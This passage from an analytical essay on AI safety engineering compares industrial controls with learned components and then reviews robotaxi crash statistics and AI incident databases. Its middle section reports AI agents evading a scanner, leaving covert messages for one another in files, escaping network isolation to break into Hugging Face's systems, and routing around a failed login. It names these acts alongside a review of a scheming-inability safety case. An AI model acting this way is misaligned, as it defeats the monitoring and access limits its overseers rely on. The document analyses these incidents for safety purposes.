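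Ordinary mistakes can also do damage on a scale that people often associate with much more capable AI. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026) examines Google DeepMind's argument that its model Gemini 2.5 Pro could not cause severe harm by covertly pursuing aims its developers did not intend. The argument relied on the claim that people under normal oversight cannot cause severe harm, so a model would need exceptional stealth to do so. The reviewers give two counterexamples, Knight Capital and the CrowdStrike outage of July 2024, when a faulty update to security software crashed 8.5 million Windows computers. In both cases, a single change got past ordinary controls and caused the damage. Knight's loss was below the reviewers' $1 billion threshold for severe harm, but the CrowdStrike outage cost an estimated $2 billion or more in the United Kingdom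 alone.

All this makes a good case that AI systems need ordinary safety engineering, but it does not establish that this is enough. Kroll and colleagues themselves leave open whether Leveson's methods must change for systems that developers specify through examples instead of a written procedure.

### What learned components add

People who think learned components bring new dangers can accept nearly all of that argument. They argue that safety engineers need to know what a component is supposed to do and how it might fail, and that nobody knows this well enough for a learned one.

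Although engineers could identify the danger of MCAS from its rules, they cannot identify a vision system's errors from its internal values. A safety analysis normally lists the ways each part can fail, but for a learned component that list has no clear end. Testers can sample the component's errors, but it may still fail on a case that looks trivial to a person.

Learned components are also difficult to repair. Koopman counts two failed attempts by Waymo to correct its cars' behaviour around school buses. A change to a learned component can break other behaviours, and nobody can list the behaviours that depend on each of its values. Changes can break programmed software too, as happened with Power Peg, but a programmer can at least search for every function that uses a particular counter.

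Agents provide the best evidence for something new. OpenAI describes a long-running model that took several steps to get around a scanner and openly wrote that this was their purpose. Each step could look acceptable on its own, even though together they could lead to an outcome nobody would have approved. OpenAI paused internal use of the model and added monitoring of whole sequences of actions. A person who approves steps one at a time, as users of coding agents often do, may be unable to see where they lead.

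During a cybersecurity test in July 2026, OpenAI's models were cut off from the internet but could use an internal service that supplied software packages. 日本時事新聞 reports that agents which were supposed to be isolated from one another left messages in files on this service. They also used it to reach the internet and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. A cybersecurity test may encourage such behaviour, so the incident is weak evidence of how often agents do this in ordinary work, but it shows that they can find a route their developers failed to close.

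In Leveson's method, engineers look for hazards by modelling the system and searching the model for paths that lead to a dangerous state. The fault in Amazon's address records followed one such path, and Amazon can block that fault by closing the path. But an agent that meets an obstacle can try another path, as the PocketOS agent did after its login failed. Closing the known paths therefore reduces the risk from an agent less than it reduces the risk from an ordinary software fault.

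Defenders of the ordinary view can fairly reply that people behave like this all the time. Wanda Holbrook climbed over a wall instead of walking around to another door. Companies have long protected themselves against resourceful employees with locked rooms, limited access and rules that require two signatures, and an engineer can treat an agent as a capable insider instead of a faulty part. But most companies may soon have more agents to supervise than they have ever had employees. OpenAI used 10,000 agents on a single mathematical problem, according to 日本時事新聞, and no person can follow what that many agents are doing.

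The two views conflict less than their supporters suggest. Kroll and colleagues explain well why wrong outputs did so much damage in these accidents. Their opponents are right that it is harder to predict what a learned component will do and, if it is an agent, how it will do it. In practice, the two sides disagree about how far a company can rely on tests of the component itself.

### Which industrial controls carry over

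Controls that work without anyone having to predict the learned component's behaviour carry over well, unlike those that depend on a complete description of that behaviour.

| Control | Does it carry over? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Interlock or cap outside the learned component | Yes | Engineers can test it by sending a forbidden command |
| Narrow permission | Yes, with care | An agent may find another key or another way to the same result |
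| Automatic stop and a way to undo actions | Yes | They limit the damage whatever the cause |
| Staged release | Partly | It reveals common faults but can miss rare ones |
| Backup copies and second opinions | Partly | Similar components can make the same mistake |
| A person as the fallback | Partly | Attention declines when errors are rare |
| Failure rates from component tests | Partly | They apply to the tested version under the tested conditions |
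| Checking the rules against a specification | No | There are no readable rules and no complete specification |
| Correcting the rule that caused an accident | Only in programmed parts | Retraining can change other behaviour |

Caps and interlocks have to be independent of the component they restrain. The Therac-20's circuits were independent, but Tesla's visibility warning apparently is not. OpenAI's switch stops the models' output if the switch itself fails. This follows an old industrial principle, by which a well-designed machine guard cuts the power when its own circuit fails.

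Permissions need more care with agents than with scripts, because an agent may find another way to do what a blocked command would have done. The restriction has to block every route the agent could take to the harmful result, such as the loss of live data.

Identical copies of a model make the same mistakes, so a backup has to differ from the original. Different sensors can help, and so can a second model with a different task, as in Shin's experiment with overlooked findings in radiology.

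Aviation and nuclear power combine many of these controls in a safety case, which is a structured, evidence-based argument that a system is safe enough for a particular use. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, from September 2026, proposes requiring developers to have structured safety documents before they continue training their most advanced models by trial and error. It calls full safety cases an "aspirational north star" because new and complex behaviour emerges as models become more capable.

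Some of the work behind a safety case transfers easily to machine-learned systems. The reviewers of DeepMind's argument judged how critical the system was from the severity of the possible harm, people's exposure to it and whether anyone could control it. This requires knowing where a company uses a model and what the model can affect, but not how the model works inside. Another usual step, calculating how often the system will still fail after all the precautions, is much harder for a learned component because nobody can list its possible faults or be sure that tests resemble the conditions it will meet. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* notes that DeepMind had not published these analyses with its argument, so the reviewers could not check whether they existed.

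Adding controls can also create new dangers. The sociologist Charles Perrow argued that extra safeguards make a complex system more complex, and at Warsaw a safeguard contributed to the accident. Kroll and colleagues side with Leveson, who thinks that a control helps if engineers derive it from a model of the whole system and keep it up to date. Both prefer to redesign the system to remove the hazard. This is often possible for coding agents, because an agent that works only on a copy of a database cannot delete the original. But a driverless taxi has to share the street with people, so their safety will continue to depend partly on whether a learned component recognises them.

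## How often these systems cause harm, and what the records leave out

Investigators choose accidents because of their outcome, so the cases compared so far cannot show how often automated systems cause harm. Calculating a rate requires knowing how often harm occurred and how much people used the system, including when nothing happened. One deleted database in a month would be much more alarming if coding agents had carried out 1,000 tasks than if they had carried out a billion. The records also seldom include near misses.

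Driverless taxis have the best figures, mainly because Waymo publishes how far its cars drive.

### Waymo's comparison with human drivers

By the end of June 2026, Waymo's cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver in Phoenix, San Francisco, Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta. Waymo calculates that they had 82 percent fewer crashes with any injury than average human drivers would have had over the same distance (about 183 instead of 1,024), and 95 percent fewer with a serious injury or death (about three instead of 58).

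Waymo's researchers take data on its crashes from the reports that companies must send to NHTSA, and data on human drivers' crashes from police records for the same areas. They leave out freeways and count crashes regardless of who caused them. Because crowded streets have more crashes, they give more weight to the parts of each city where Waymo's cars drive most. They also raise the human figure for injury crashes, since drivers do not report about 32 percent of these to the police.

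The researchers count vehicles in crashes instead of crashes. Suppose two people each drive 100 miles and then hit each other. That is one crash in 200 miles, but each driver crashed once in 100 miles. A driverless car that crashes once in 100 miles has done as well as they did, but would look twice as bad compared with a rate of one crash per 200 miles.

In September 2026 Waymo announced that "at least 841 people" had avoided injuries. According to a footnote, this is the estimated number of injury crashes prevented, assuming each would have injured at least one person. "At least" is too strong, because the estimate depends on an adjustment for unreported crashes. Without that adjustment, the figure would be about 510, and the reduction would be 74 percent instead of 82, which is still large.

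### An independent check

The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research organisation funded by American car insurers, made its own comparison. In *Rise of the machines*, Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026) started with 1,692 federal crash records from July 2021 to December 2024, covering all companies with Level 4 cars. Removing duplicates, such as crashes that both Cruise and its owner, General Motors, had to report, left 977 separate incidents. They then removed incidents that happened off public roads or with a person driving, and those that weren't real crashes, such as a parking gate's arm touching a car.

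They read the descriptions of the remaining 736 and asked whether a reasonable person would have reported each one to the police if the car had not had expensive sensors and a well-known brand. They answered "yes" or "maybe" for 159. Waymo's driverless cars, which had covered about 50 million miles, were involved in 64 of these. Their rate was 68 percent lower than that of human drivers, with a margin of error from 60 to 75 percent.

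The two comparisons agree closely on injuries, although they arrive there differently:

| | Waymo | Teoh and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Driverless miles | 271.3 million, to June 2026 | About 50 million, to December 2024 |
| Adjustment for unreported crashes | Adds them to the human total | Removes minor crashes from Waymo's total |
| Waymo's injury crashes per million miles | 0.67 | 0.28 |
| Human drivers' injury crashes per million miles | 3.77 | 1.49 |
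| Reduction | 82% | 81% |

The gap between the two crash rates for human drivers is widest in San Francisco, where Waymo uses 6.71 injury crashes per million miles and Teoh and colleagues use 1.27. Unreported crashes explain only a factor of about 1.5 in this roughly fivefold difference. Most of the rest is presumably because Waymo gives more weight to the busiest streets, while Teoh and colleagues' rate covers the whole urban area, including Oakland.

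Comparing Waymo's higher rate, 0.67, with the lower human rate, 1.49, is deliberately harsh on Waymo, because it counts every minor injury in a Waymo crash but only the human crashes reported to the police. Waymo's rate is still 55 percent lower. The choice of human benchmark therefore mainly affects how large Waymo's advantage is, rather than whether it has one.

The IIHS results are weaker for particular kinds of crash. Waymo's cars drove into the back of another vehicle twice, a rate 91 percent below that of human drivers. Other vehicles hit them from behind 13 times, which is 40 percent below the human rate, but the difference could be due to chance. They had three crashes with cyclists, about as many as expected of human drivers, but too few to establish much. In Waymo's larger and newer dataset, its cars had 86 percent fewer cyclist injury crashes than human drivers.

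### What the comparison leaves open

About half of the Waymo cars in the IIHS sample were empty, so there were fewer occupants to be hurt. *We Still Don’t Know if Robotaxis Are Safer Than Human Drivers* (Zipper, 2026) reports Koopman's estimate that lower occupancy alone should cut harm to a taxi's occupants by two thirds. The estimate is based on a robotaxi being empty half the time and carrying one person the other half, while an ordinary taxi carries one or two. Waymo replies that crashes in which an airbag inflates have fallen by a similar amount, and airbags inflate whether or not anyone is inside. Empty cars also cannot explain the 93 percent reduction in injury crashes with pedestrians.

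Henry Liu, an engineering professor at the University of Michigan, told Zipper that Waymo has mostly driven on streets with speed limits of 35 mph or less. Excluding freeways from the comparison with human drivers only partly corrects for this. In the IIHS sample, at least 37 percent of human drivers' crashes happened on roads with limits of 45 mph or more, compared with 6 percent of Waymo's. Nobody has published how far either group drove on such roads, so their crash rates there are unknown.

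The human average also includes people who are drunk, tired or looking at a phone. It is the right comparison for judging whether replacing today's drivers would reduce crashes, but it is too easy a test of whether a car drives as well as a sober, attentive person. Taxi drivers would also be a useful comparison, but Waymo says no public data cover their crashes and mileage across a wide range of outcomes. The group Impact NYC nevertheless claimed that Waymo has more serious or fatal crashes than New York's for-hire fleet. Miller (2026) rejects the claim. Waymo has had so few serious crashes that such a result can depend on how an analyst classifies two or three of them.

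Missy Cummings, who studies automated systems at George Mason University, objects that safety figures are of little use without details of how much remote staff help the cars. The crash rate measures Waymo's whole service, including its software, remote staff and choice of where to drive, so it cannot show how much of the safety comes from the learned components. It also leaves out dangerous driving that doesn't end in a collision, such as when Waymo's cars illegally passed stopped school buses.

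A lower crash rate per mile could still mean more crashes if robotaxis lead people to travel more by car. Waymo thinks this unlikely, because total driving would have to rise by over 80 percent. That figure is too low if robotaxis only replace human drivers. At 18 percent of the human injury-crash rate, more than five robotaxi miles could replace each human-driven mile before injury crashes increased. But a robotaxi trip that replaces a train journey or a walk adds car travel.

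### Why deaths take so many miles to measure

Fatal crashes are rare, so a good record over a short distance is weak evidence of safety. If a fleet has a constant rate of r deaths per mile, its chance of driving N miles without a death is e^(−rN), which falls to 5 percent when rN is about 3. After N miles without a death, we can therefore be 95 percent confident that the true rate is below about 3/N. The earlier calculation for school buses uses the same rule.

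The distance needed grows as human driving becomes safer. NHTSA's *Early Estimate of Motor Vehicle Traffic* (2026) gives the US road death rates for 2024 and 2025, and Potter's *US Road Deaths Drop To One Of Their Lowest Levels In History* reports the latest figure.

| Period | Deaths per 100 million miles | Death-free miles needed to match it |
|---|---|---|
| 2024 | 1.19 | About 250 million |
| 2025 | 1.10 | About 273 million |
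| First half of 2026 | 1.02 | About 294 million |

Waymo's total is in this range, but by January 2026 its cars had been in two fatal crashes in about 127 million miles, though Waymo was not directly responsible for either. After two deaths, the upper limit rises from 3/N to about 6.3/N, so it would take a total of about 570 million miles without a third death to bring the limit down to the 2025 rate. Koopman estimates that a clear comparison will require around 2 billion miles. Waymo agrees that it does not yet have enough miles to draw conclusions about deaths alone, and it reports them together with serious injuries.

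Matthew Raifman, a researcher at the University of California, Berkeley, divided Waymo's miles by the two deaths in crashes involving its cars and got a worse result than the national average of one death per 80 million miles. But two deaths are compatible with any rate from about 0.2 to 5.7 per 100 million miles, a range that includes the national average. The calculation also repeats the mistake of comparing crashes with vehicles. The national figure counts a death once, however many vehicles were in the crash, while Raifman's counts it in full against Waymo even if only one of the vehicles was a Waymo car.

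The IIHS data allow a fairer comparison. Human drivers in Waymo's areas were in 4,895 fatal crashes over 222 billion miles on roads other than freeways, or about 2.2 per 100 million miles. At that rate, Waymo's cars would have been in 2.8 fatal crashes over the distance they had driven, and they were in two. This is not evidence that Waymo's cars kill either more or fewer people than human drivers do.

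All these calculations assume a constant rate, and software updates can change it. Koopman wants companies to "reset the odometer" after a major update, but even at four million miles a week, one version would need more than a year to cover 250 million miles, and Waymo would have replaced it by then. Waymo combines the miles from all its versions, because splitting them would leave too few crashes in each group to analyse. However, a dangerous new release could then go unnoticed for months because the long-term average would still look good.

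### The child in Santa Monica

On 23 January 2026, a Waymo car in Santa Monica hit a child who had run out from behind a double-parked SUV. The child had minor injuries and walked to the pavement afterwards. Waymo said its car braked from about 17 mph to under 6 mph before the impact, and that according to its model a fully attentive human driver would have hit the child at about 14 mph (KQED, *Waymo Under Federal Investigation After Robotaxi Strikes Child Outside Elementary School*). A car at 14 mph has more than five times the kinetic energy it has at 6 mph, so if the model is right, the car's quick reaction made the impact much less severe.

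The car was within two blocks of a primary school at drop-off time, with other children, a crossing guard and several double-parked vehicles nearby. NHTSA opened an investigation, PE26001, into whether the car showed "appropriate caution" in these conditions before the child appeared, whether it kept to the speed limit, and what it did after the impact.

If Waymo's car had approached at 15 mph instead of 17 and braked equally hard from the same point, it would probably have stopped before reaching the child. With steady braking, stopping distance grows with the square of speed, so the distance in which the car slowed from 17 to 6 mph would have been enough to stop a car travelling at just under 16 mph (17² − 6² = 253, and √253 ≈ 15.9).

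Waymo used its model to compare reactions once the child was visible, which does not resolve NHTSA's question. A careful driver who saw children and double-parked cars might already have slowed down. Billy Riggs, who studies automated vehicles at the University of San Francisco, pointed out to KQED that many drivers speed in school zones and that a faster car would have done much more harm. So the car may have driven better than the average person there and still have been going too fast. Crash statistics count one minor-injury crash whether or not the car was going too fast.

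### Counts without mileage

Other companies with driverless cars publish little or no mileage, and the federal reporting order does not require it. Axios' *Autonomous vehicles' blind spot* (2026) notes that researchers therefore cannot calculate meaningful rates or compare companies. The order also covers driver-assistance systems such as Tesla's Autopilot, but without mileage its crash reports cannot show whether partial automation makes driving safer. The better evidence comes from a few thousand Waymo cars that never rely on a driver's attention, so it does not show how safe the roughly two million Teslas with Autosteer are.

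Researchers can still compare the kinds of crashes that companies report. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026) does this for every company covered by the order, and acknowledges that the method cannot measure rates. Shares alone can be misleading, as Waymo's figures show. Its rate of rear-end injury crashes is 48 percent below the human rate, yet these make up about 48 percent of its injury crashes, compared with 17 percent for human drivers. Their share is larger because Waymo's rates for other crashes, especially at junctions, are much further below the human rates.

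A change in the number of reports can be equally misleading. Until June 2025, companies had to report any physical contact. NHTSA then set minimum damage thresholds for reporting, closer to those for police reports. Teoh and colleagues judged 78 percent of the incidents they read too minor for a reasonable person to report, so the new rule could sharply reduce the number of reports even if the cars were no safer.

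Conversely, reports of problems can increase after a manufacturer adds machine learning to an existing product because the product is used more. Suppose hospitals use a device that guides surgeons' instruments in 10,000 operations a year and file five reports of problems. After the manufacturer adds a learned component, they use it in 100,000 operations and file 30. Reports have increased sixfold, but the rate has fallen from 5 to 3 per 10,000 operations. Publicity can also lead hospitals to report problems they would previously have ignored, while surgeons may fail to notice that the device contributed to an injury. A rise in reports is a good reason to investigate, but researchers would need to compare similar operations with and without the learned component to find out whether it caused harm.

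### Incident databases

For systems other than cars, many researchers use public collections of AI accidents. The AI Incident Database accepts submissions and groups published articles under numbered incidents, so several articles about one accident can be counted as one incident. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) runs a monitor that gathers news articles and uses AI to summarise and classify them.

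The OECD entry on PocketOS is labelled as having an AI-generated summary and AI-generated reasons for calling the event an incident. It reports "significant data loss" but omits the recovery. PocketOS's customers rent out cars, but the entry lists real estate among the affected industries, perhaps because its summary calls PocketOS a "rental management platform". The AI Incident Database entry reproduces PC Gamer's article, which mentions the recovery. A researcher who used only the OECD entry would get both the data loss and the industry wrong.

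One bad entry does not show how often the monitor makes mistakes. Both collections also depend on publicity, which is a more general weakness. Crane's post about PocketOS reached newspapers around the world. The Railway customer who had lost a volume eleven days earlier described it in a support thread, which journalists were much less likely to notice. A growing number of entries may therefore reflect more accidents, more use of AI or more interest from the press.

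*AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (2026) divides the AI Incident Database's self-driving incidents by the miles automated cars drove in California, to account for how much the cars are used. The result is 1.67 incidents per million miles, with no statistically clear trend in either the count or the rate. The paper compares this with about 2.1 police-reported crashes per million miles for human drivers, with the caveat that the database includes near misses and software faults. The database also includes incidents from outside California, while the 23.4 million miles were all driven there. Waymo alone drove 28 million driverless miles in Phoenix between 2021 and 2024, so the calculation leaves out a large part of the driving. The human figure apparently counts crashes rather than the vehicles involved.

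Mandatory reporting for automated cars is much better than this, because a company has to report a crash even if no journalist hears of it. But companies can still black out parts of their descriptions, and in some cases have removed the whole text. The records do not distinguish remote workers who steer a car from those who only advise it, so they cannot be used to answer Cummings's question about remote staff. A company can also leave out the most important fact, as Cruise did in its reports on the San Francisco dragging.

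Teoh and colleagues recommend clearly marking one main record for each crash, rating injuries on the scale police already use, and collecting monthly mileage from every company, separated by place and by whether a person was supervising. Waymo supports better reporting, according to Axios, and an industry association has proposed a national data repository, but legislation in Congress has stalled.
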